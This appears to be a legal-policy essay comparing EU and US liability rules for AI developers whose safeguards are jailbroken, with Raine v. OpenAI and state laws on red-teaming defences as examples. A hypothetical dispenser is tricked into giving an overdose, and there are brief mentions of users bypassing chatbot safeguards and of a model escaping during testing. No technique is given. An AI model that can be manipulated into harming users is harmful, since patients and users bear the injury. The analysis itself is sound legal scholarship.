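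If the dispenser met Article 15, the court would take this into account but could still find a defect. A patient may reasonably expect that nobody can manipulate her dispenser into releasing an overdose, whatever level of resilience the regulator considers appropriate. But a successful jailbreak doesn't prove a defect. If the nephew were a professional hacker who had spent three months attacking the machine, the company could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a household device to withstand that. The directive also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so the company can improve its safeguard after the accident without conceding that the old one was defective.

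Breach of a safety requirement has a more definite effect. Under Article 10 of the directive, the court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. The patient would no longer have to convince the court of what people are entitled to expect from a pill dispenser. The company would have to prove that its product was not defective. It might succeed if the breach had little to do with safety in practice, but probably not if the dispenser lacked a required defence against manipulation.

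This presumption applies to a *product* that does not comply, and that wording could matter a great deal for AI developers. Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for the system itself, so a badly protected dispenser fits the wording. Article 55 mostly sets duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, such as attacking the model to test it, recording the results and reporting incidents. A provider that skipped its adversarial testing has broken the law, but it could argue that the model itself broke no product requirement. The claimant could reply that Article 55 also requires the provider to mitigate risks and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity, and that these are visible in the product. Courts will have to decide whether a breach of Article 55 triggers the presumption. The code of practice is voluntary, so departing from it cannot trigger the presumption on its own.

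A claimant needs evidence to show any of this, and the company holds most of it. Article 9 of the directive therefore requires the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible case. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to hand over the required evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The company may therefore have to disclose its red-team logs even if they weaken its defense.

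The directive also makes causation easier to prove. Once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, as an overdose is when a dose limit fails. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. Language models may well qualify for this rule, since even their developers often can't explain why a particular wording works. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

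### What can the company argue in its defence?

Under Article 11 of the directive, a company isn't liable if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The law must have caused the defect, so compliance alone isn't enough. A company could use this defence if, for example, a regulation required the dispenser to read out an official leaflet word for word and the leaflet gave the wrong dose. Article 15 of the AI Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider, so a company could rarely claim that the article forced it to build a weak one.

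A second defence applies if the company proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It doesn't matter what the company itself knew or how hard it looked. If a published paper had described the nephew's trick, the defence would probably fail even if the company's testers had never read the paper.

The outcome may depend on how the court describes the defect. The company will say the defect was the dispenser's vulnerability to this particular wording, which no one had tried before. The patient will say the defect was leaving a dangerous decision to a language model, and that everyone in the field knew such models can be jailbroken. Her description seems more natural for a dispenser, because the company could have put the dose limit outside the model. The company's description is more convincing if it had used every available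 protection and the attacker found a completely new way around them.

The defence also weakens with time. It depends on what people could discover when the product went on sale or during the period when it was "within the manufacturer's control", and a company keeps that control as long as it can update the software. Once somebody posts the jailbreak, the company can no longer call the weakness undiscoverable. It usually can't argue that the dispenser was safe on the day of sale either, because Article 11 rules out that argument if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within the manufacturer's control.

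Member states may keep older national rules that make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, and may introduce new rules of this kind for specific types of product if they are proportionate and in the public interest. The company could therefore have this defence in one member state but not in another.

Under Article 13 of the directive, the company can't reduce its liability to the patient with its most obvious argument, that the nephew did it. When a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. The company may be able to recover some of the money from the nephew under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that. This rule applies only if the product is defective. If the court decides that the dispenser was as safe as anyone could expect, the company owes her nothing and she can sue only the nephew.

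If the patient jailbreaks the dispenser herself, however, the court may reduce or refuse compensation because of her own fault. The company can't use its terms of service or any other contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive. National law can't do so either, so a member state could not pass a statute shielding compliant developers from these claims.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

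The Product Liability Directive leaves claims for careless conduct to national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. If a claimant showed that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, the court would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

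In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal matters most to people whose harm falls outside the Product Liability Directive. The rejected job candidate, for instance, has to rely on her country's own law, such as its rules on negligence or discrimination. Some national rules already give considerable weight to a breach of statute. Under the German Civil Code, a person who culpably breaks a statute meant to protect others is liable for the harm this causes. The German courts would have to decide whether a particular duty in the AI Act is meant to protect individuals in this sense.

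### Breach and compliance in American law

American tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in works called Restatements. Courts often follow these but don't have to.

A claimant who alleges negligence normally has to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have acted differently. If the company broke a safety statute, she may be able to rely on the breach instead, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The statute must have been designed to prevent the kind of accident that occurred, and she must belong to the group it was designed to protect. In some states, the breach then establishes that the company was careless, unless the company has a recognised excuse. Other states treat the breach only as evidence of carelessness.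 California presumes the company was careless unless it shows that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

A developer's breach of a state frontier-model law may not help a claimant much. A person injured by a jailbreak of Tern 2, whose developer cut its promised testing short, would have to prove that the full testing would probably have prevented her injury. The attorney general would not have to prove this. She would also face the objection that the legislature aimed California's SB 53 at catastrophes, not injuries like hers. The act doesn't give her a right to sue, but that alone would not necessarily stop a court from using it to judge whether the developer took reasonable care.

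Complying with a statute does even less to defend a developer than breaching one does to prove negligence. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. The usual justification is that legislators set minimum standards and can't anticipate every situation. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be driving carelessly.

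Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury may consider that but can still find the product defective. A comment allows occasional exceptions, for example where a recent and thorough rule addresses the exact point in dispute. SB 53 would hardly qualify, because it leaves the choice of tests and safeguards to the developer.

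A developer might also argue that it followed industry practice. The classic case rejecting that defense is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working radio sets, and few tug companies supplied them. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common practice is usually prudent but can't be the measure of prudence, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a device that is available and cheap.

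Industry practice counts for less in an American negligence case than under the AI Act. A developer that omits a defence because hardly any competitors use it yet may satisfy a European regulator, but an American jury could still find the developer negligent if the defence was inexpensive and the danger serious.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Developers in California also can't argue as a defense that the model acted by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), enacted that October, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". If the dispenser released a double dose without anyone having tricked it, the company couldn't escape liability by blaming the model.

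The law takes away very little from defendants. It preserves all other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and another person's fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, calls the excluded defence "theoretical" and notes that nobody appeared to have used it in California. In the closest example, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about discounts. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and rejected it.

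TechNet, a trade group, warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill doesn't change the basis for liability. The text supports the committee, since a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. It is harder to say where the excluded defence ends. The law bars a company from arguing that the model acted autonomously but lets it argue that it could not foresee what the model did, and the two arguments could rely on almost the same facts.

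AB 316 has even less effect in a jailbreak case, because the developer can blame the person who got round the safeguards instead of blaming the model.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI did this in the best-known American case on the subject. Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT for his schoolwork and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it, died by suicide at 16. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with claims for wrongful death and unfair competition.

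The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If true, this would be a strong point for the family, because it would show that the company already had a protection available.

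In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company said that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm, and that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. It also argued that he had repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The chat logs are under seal, so the public can't check either account.

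These arguments concern causation, foreseeability and the user's own fault, all of which AB 316 leaves open. Whether they succeed may depend mainly on foreseeability. In California, misuse of a product defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards are hard to describe that way, because developers employ people to make them. OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards for long conversations when the family sued, which suggests that it knew of a weakness there. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, a jury could assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the damages, although it might hesitate to assign much to a 16-year-old in distress.

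None of the frontier-model laws was in force in California when the parents sued, so neither side can build its case on compliance with them. Other families have used an older statute. Four of eight lawsuits against OpenAI that were covered by one motion, not including *Raine*, relied on negligence per se. All four cite the section of California's penal code on aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). These families will have to show that a company can violate a criminal law on deliberate encouragement through its chatbot's output.

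The court has combined *Raine* with similar lawsuits so that one judge can manage them together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases in February 2026, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability doesn't apply. The families answer that they are suing over design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. No ruling on this point appears to have been made public by early December, and no jury has heard the *Raine* case. If OpenAI wins, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless. In the EU, the new directive settles whether strict product liability applies to software.

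The two legal systems also differ when a user harms somebody else. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families have sued OpenAI in a federal court in Florida. In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It asked again in November, after the claimants amended their complaints (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). American courts often hold that a crime by someone else breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, the crime wouldn't reduce the developer's liability, but the claimants would first have to show that a chatbot that provides factual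 information is defective.

### One overdose, two makers

In a variation on the example of the patient with the talking dispenser, two companies, Alder and Birch, sell nearly identical machines. Alder followed a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant parts of Article 15. The company spent six weeks attacking its dispenser, fixed what it found, and added a second model that reviews unusual requests. Birch did no testing and left out the second model, although all its competitors use one, so its dispenser doesn't comply with Article 15. The nephew's trick is new, and it works on both machines.

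In the EU version, both makers are subject to the Product Liability Directive. In the American version, assume that the accident happens in a state which follows both Restatements and requires makers of such devices to test and harden them as Alder did. (Federal law on medical devices can block some state claims, a complication that the example leaves out.)

| What the patient has to establish | Against Alder, which complied | Against Birch, which did not |
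|---|---|---|
| EU: the dispenser was defective | She must prove it | The court presumes it, and Birch must disprove it |
| EU: the defect caused the overdose | The court presumes it once she has proved the defect | The court presumes it |
| US: the company was negligent | She must show that a reasonable maker would have done more than the statute requires | The breach of the statute shows it |
| US: the negligence caused the overdose | She must prove it | She must prove it |

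The patient suing Alder has to show that a compliant company should still have done more. Her expert points out that a simple two-euro timer could lock the tablet compartment for six hours, whatever the model does. No manufacturer uses one, and the standard doesn't require it. An American jury could still find Alder negligent, for the reason Judge Hand gave about the radios. A European court could decide that people are entitled to expect a dose limit that no one can bypass by persuading the model. Alder's best answer is that a locked compartment would endanger patients who need an extra dose in an emergency. The court would then have to weigh that danger against the risk of overdose, and Alder's compliance would help to show that it had considered the choice seriously.

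The patient doesn't need the timer to show that Birch's product fell short. Birch could argue that the same trick worked on Alder's machine, so the missing tests and the missing second model made no difference. In the United States, this argument could defeat the claim based on the breached statute, because the patient must prove that obeying the statute would have prevented the overdose. She would then have to bring in the timer after all. In the EU, Birch would have to rebut the presumptions itself, using evidence from a competitor's product, and the patient could still answer with the timer. Because Birch never looked for the weakness, it would also find it hard to prove that nobody could have discovered it, although a European court would apply the same objective test to both companies.

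If the trick had been an old one that Alder's second model stops, the patient would have no injury to sue Alder over, and Birch would have lost its best argument.

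## Which laws promise a defence to developers who test?

A Texas law gives AI developers a defence if they discover a violation through adversarial testing, but the defence works only against the state's attorney general. Colorado adopted a similar defence in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. California considered protecting certified developers from lawsuits by people their products injure, but legislators removed that protection before the governor signed the bill.

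People call both kinds of protection a "safe harbour", so they are easy to confuse. If the maker of the talking pill dispenser has a defence against the regulator, the attorney general can't make it pay a penalty, but the patient who took the second dose can still sue. If the maker has a defence against the patient's claim, she bears the cost of her injury herself. Only the second kind of defence is a compliance shield, a rule under which meeting a regulatory duty bars or limits a claim for damages.

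The strength of the protection also varies. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant has proved her case, but the company must show that it qualifies. A rebuttable presumption, for example that the company was careful, is weaker because the claimant can overcome it with evidence.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | Who certifies it | Which claims it bars | What defeats the defence |
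|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data-security law (2018) | Follow a recognised security framework | Nobody; a court decides afterwards | Tort claims over a data breach | A security programme that falls short of the framework |
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Discover the violation through testing, feedback or another listed route | Nobody | The attorney general's only | Discovery by a route not on the list |
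| Colorado's 2024 law, replaced before it took effect | Discover and cure the violation, and follow a recognised risk framework | Nobody | The attorney general's only | Failure to cure, or to follow a framework |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Get the model or application certified | A private body that the attorney general has designated | Claims for personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct, or no certificate at the time of the injury |
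| California SB 813, as signed in 2026 | Nothing; audits are voluntary | Auditors, some with a state designation | None | Not applicable |
| Federal RISE Act, proposed in 2025 | Publish and update documents about the model | Nobody | Claims over errors when professionals use the model | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or outdated documents |
| Illinois SB 3444, proposed in 2026 | Publish safety and transparency documents | Nobody | Claims over the largest disasters | Intent or recklessness |

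### Ohio's older model

Ohio's 2018 law concerns stolen personal data, not AI, but it shows how a defence based on compliance works. A company whose customers sue in tort, claiming that poor security led to a data breach, has an affirmative defence if it kept a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Several frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) qualify. A small shop needs a less elaborate programme than a bank, because the requirements depend on a company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

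Nobody has to approve the programme in advance. The company raises the defence after it is sued, and must then prove that its programme was good enough. The defence doesn't cover contract claims, so a customer whose contract promised encryption can still sue if the company stored her data without it.

Other states have varied this approach. According to Mondaq's *Texas Provides Small Businesses With Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*, Utah extended the defence beyond tort claims, and Tennessee barred class actions unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Connecticut allows tort claims but generally rules out punitive damages. In 2025 Texas adopted the weakest version, according to the article. It covers only firms with fewer than 250 employees, and the Texas Legislature listed the security frameworks that qualify. This law is separate from the state's AI law.

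There is little evidence on whether Ohio's law made companies more secure or changed the outcome of lawsuits. No prominent ruling appears to have depended on the defence. One likely reason is that a company must prove detailed facts about its security to establish the defence, and many data-breach cases are dismissed or settled before that stage. Legislators in other states found the law appealing enough to copy, but that does not show that it works.

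Ohio's model is also harder to apply to jailbreaks. Ohio could refer to frameworks that security staff had used for years, whereas the European standard on attacks against AI systems is still a draft and largely lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. When one of Ohio's frameworks changes, companies have a year to comply, which is a long time if the change responds to a jailbreak that people are already sharing.

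### Texas: a defence against the attorney general

Texas enacted its AI law on 22 June 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the law prohibits developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the attorney general can seek a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

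A court cannot hold a company liable in such an action if the company discovered the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same applies if it discovered the violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or by following state agencies' guidelines. Unlike testing, an internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework.

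The defence also does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company whose red team found a violation in March and whose managers did nothing about it until the attorney general sued in December. A court might reject that result as absurd.

A separate provision encourages repairs. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies where necessary, the attorney general can't sue. A company that red-teams its product thoroughly will probably find it easier to identify and cure the problem in time, but a company that has never tested anything gets the same opportunity.

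The attorney general's notice might itself count as feedback, since it also comes from someone who believes that a violation has occurred. A company could then get a complete defence from the letter that warns it of a lawsuit. A court would probably avoid this result, since otherwise the attorney general could hardly ever win.

The testing defence may have little practical effect because many of the prohibitions depend on intent, and red-teaming mostly finds things that a developer didn't intend. A company that intends to discriminate already knows that without testing. Suppose instead that the maker of the CV-screening program finds through testing that it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Under the Texas law, that difference isn't enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate, so the company may not need the defence.

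Another part of the same section, which matters more for jailbreaks, bars courts from holding a company liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. If a user gets round an image generator's safeguards to make illegal pictures, the attorney general can't obtain a penalty from the developer under this law, even if the developer never tested the safeguards. This protects developers far more broadly than the red-teaming defence does, and gives them no reason to test.

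These defences don't protect a developer from an injured person's ordinary tort claim. They apply to "an action under this section", which only the attorney general can bring. HB 149 gives individuals no right to sue for a breach of it, so the patient with the pill dispenser could not sue under that law, but she could still sue for negligence or a defective product.

Texas also lets approved companies try out new AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives certain licensing rules. The attorney general can't pursue a participant for breaking a waived rule during that period. But the state can't waive the law's core prohibitions. "Testing" here means trying out a product under supervision, which need not involve attacking it.

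### Colorado: a defence that nobody used

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI offered a similar defence but required more of companies. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a company would have had to discover the violation through adversarial testing, feedback it had encouraged, or internal review. It would also have had to cure the violation and otherwise comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's.

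The company had to prove that it met these conditions. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) expressly limited the defence to enforcement actions by the attorney general. A company could not have used it against a rejected job applicant who sued under anti-discrimination law.

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing Colorado's 2024 AI law before it took effect, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions such as those about jobs, housing and credit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

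Colorado's replacement law contains no defence for companies that red-team. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, this loss matters less than it appears to. The legislature also dropped the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to run a risk-management programme, so developers have fewer duties they could be accused of breaching.

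Companies still get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. The attorney general can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the 60-day provision expires in 2030. As in Texas, a company doesn't need to have tested anything to get this chance.

The Colorado General Assembly rejected a general protection from private lawsuits. Complying with the new law is no defence under any other law, and people can still bring existing claims, including those for defective products. But a developer facing a discrimination claim has one protection, because it is liable only to the extent that its customer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to.

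Suppose an employer buys the CV-screening program and uses it to choose tenants for flats it owns. If the rankings discriminate against a protected group, a rejected tenant may have a claim against the employer but not the software firm. The firm would not have this protection if a job applicant distorted the ranking with a hidden instruction, because the employer would have been using the program as the firm intended.

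### California: from immunity to evidence

California's SB 813 originally offered the strongest protection. The March 2025 version would have required the attorney general to designate at least one private organisation to certify AI models and applications. The attorney general could not have changed the plans submitted by organisations applying to be certifiers. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

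The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "near total immunity" for those injuries. The defence would also have protected companies that merely used a certified product. The committee imagined a taxi firm that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the firm or the developer.

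The committee also worried that certifiers would lower their standards to win business. The bill's worst penalty for a careless certifier was losing its designation. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

Supporters of California's Senate Bill 813 included a group of academics and civil society experts, who argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than government agencies. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill's voluntary approach but warned against giving private certifiers coercive power.

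Consumer lawyers and child advocates opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, whose members might have benefited from the immunity. The Chamber objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and both it and TechNet complained that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies. In response to the case for immunity, the consumer lawyers said courts could already consider whether a company had complied with good safety standards.

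In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. The new version no longer protected deployers, and it would have been much less useful against strict liability claims, which don't depend on whether the company was careful.

Even the presumption disappeared from the bill when a state commission replaced the attorney general as the body that designates certifiers, according to summaries of successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission too and gave its work to an existing state agency.

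Under California's SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor has examined the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. The clause came from amendments in the summer of 2026, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several changes made in response to comments from interested groups.

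Suppose the dispenser's maker had known about the nephew's jailbreak for three months, and an email proves it. The patient's claim would have fared differently under each version:

- **As introduced:** the claim fails if the product had a valid certificate on the day of the overdose, unless she can prove intentional misconduct.
- **With the presumption:** the court starts from the assumption that the developer was careful, but the email can overcome it.
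- **As signed:** she has to prove her case in the ordinary way, and the jury can consider both the audit and the email.

The signed version therefore provides no defence. It adds little to the ordinary American rule that compliance is evidence of care, except that a claimant would find it hard to argue that an audit is irrelevant. An audit may also help the claimant, because the clause makes its performance relevant whatever the auditor concluded, and a report that criticised the dispenser's safeguards could be her best evidence.

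The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make them liable. The state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. One criterion is that their fees must not depend on the result. Until the agency identifies the standards, the clause on lawsuits will have little or no effect.

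### Proposals in Congress and Illinois

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over a model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. Lummis presented the bill as giving developers more legal certainty in exchange for more transparency.

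A developer would have to publish the specification that shapes its model's behaviour and a model card describing the model's purpose, evaluations and limits. It would also have to warn professionals about the model's known failures, and update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new failure. Recklessness or wilful misconduct would defeat the defence. The bill doesn't expressly require adversarial testing, but a developer that had never tested its model would have little to report in the model card.

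The patient with the dispenser would keep her claim, because she used the product herself and isn't a professional. But if her doctor had asked a language model for the right dose and relied on a wrong answer, she could sue the doctor but not the model's developer. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, sponsored by Senator Bill Cunningham, the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for a disaster if it had published its safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

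Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have kept the protection. Oddly, the bill would also have prevented victims of a mass poisoning from suing for negligence, while still allowing a single patient who took an overdose to do so. SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and yearly audits.

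A later federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also relies on compulsory audits. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published it for discussion in June 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year, and a federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass the audits.

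Other states are considering similar organisations. TechNet, which opposed SB 813 to the end, cited proposals in Ohio and Connecticut as evidence that developers could soon face several incompatible sets of best practices. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) order a study of organisations that would assess whether AI products follow best practices "for the prevention of personal injury and property damage". California's certifiers would have done almost the same job under the 2025 version of SB 813, so Virginia's legislators may soon have to decide whether a developer that passes should get any legal protection.

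## Should compliance shield developers from blame?

Compliance probably shouldn't shield developers from blame completely. A full shield from liability would make injured people bear losses that the developer could have prevented cheaply, and many developers largely choose the standard they have to meet. But courts make mistakes, and a limited shield could reduce the damage those mistakes do. Even if a statute stops a victim from suing, a developer who made a reckless decision is still morally to blame.

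### Why protect a developer that complied?

Nobody can build an unbreakable model, so supporters of a shield see little point in making a careful developer pay whenever someone breaks its model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) counts resistance to attack among the problems that researchers will probably never solve perfectly.

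Juries also judge with hindsight. They already know which wording got past the safeguard, so the trick can look obvious. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those deciding in advance thought the city should pay. More than half of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not paying.

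Ball objects that if lawsuits govern AI, judges and juries without special expertise will set the first real standards, based on whichever cases reach them. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month while it competes with China.

A shield would also make the benefit of testing more certain. At present, a developer may pay for months of red-teaming and still lose in court. A reader of *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, said American car makers have the same complaint, because they follow international safety standards to sell cars in Europe and still face lawsuits at home.

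Finally, supporters want experts to set the standard in advance, so that developers don't have to guess what a jury will think. They disagree about whether there should be a single standard. In his essay, Ball considers a central regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would protect developers that met its standards. In his later paper, he prefers several private bodies, because a company that sells downloadable models may need different rules from one that keeps its model on its own servers.

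### Ball's bargain

Under the paper's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm from other people's misuse of its model. It would lose this immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

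Developers might choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a lax body's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body with careless clients, but a careful developer could lose its protection because of someone else's failure. Ball calls the remedy blunt. When he wrote the paper, he was a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813, but he states that the views are his own.

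If a certified developer supplied the language model in the talking pill dispenser, the patient could sue that developer over her nephew's jailbreak only if the developer had been at least grossly negligent. She could still sue the maker of the dispenser, because the proposal doesn't cover physical products. The proposal also doesn't protect a developer whose model escapes during testing and harms outsiders, because no user has misused the model in that case.

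Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI to other technologies that much of the economy depends on. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company for powering a criminal's computer. These companies are heavily regulated instead. He also imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything that drinkers later did with their intelligence.

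The telephone comparison is weak in one respect, because a phone company carries a fraudster's words without shaping them, whereas a language model composes the answer and its developer has trained it to refuse some requests. The story of the spring also overstates what a negligence rule requires. The seller would pay only for harm that reasonable care could have prevented, not for all the harm that intelligent apes might do. Ball's argument is stronger for downloadable models, because a claimant can always argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers.

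In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball also suggested that companies or a standards body could agree on best practices, and that following them should protect a developer from lawsuits. A reader objected in a comment that companies that write their own standards have a financial interest in the result. The reader therefore preferred the existing rule, under which compliance with industry standards is evidence of care but doesn't bind a jury. The reader also thought a system with public oversight would be better, and Ball's later proposal includes some public oversight.

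### Why critics want developers to remain liable

The law professor Gabriel Weil agrees that nobody knows how to make the most powerful models safe, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he argues that a list of required precautions encourages developers to ask what they must do to comply. Having to pay for the harm their models cause, he says, gives them a reason to look for precautions that nobody has listed yet. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he compares developers to drivers, who are less likely to text at the wheel or make unnecessary trips if they have to pay for the injuries they cause.

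Weil would therefore hold developers of frontier models strictly liable, at least for harm caused by those models' unpredictability. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks training the largest models fits this description, but the same reasoning would hardly apply to an AI homework tutor.

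A shield also weakens the incentive to exceed the legal minimum. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that under the original version of SB 813, a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. Safeguards become outdated quickly, so the gap between what the certificate requires and what the developer could do would grow until someone updated the standard. The committee also warned that companies using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers. If a company found one and ignored it, a victim might be able to prove intentional misconduct.

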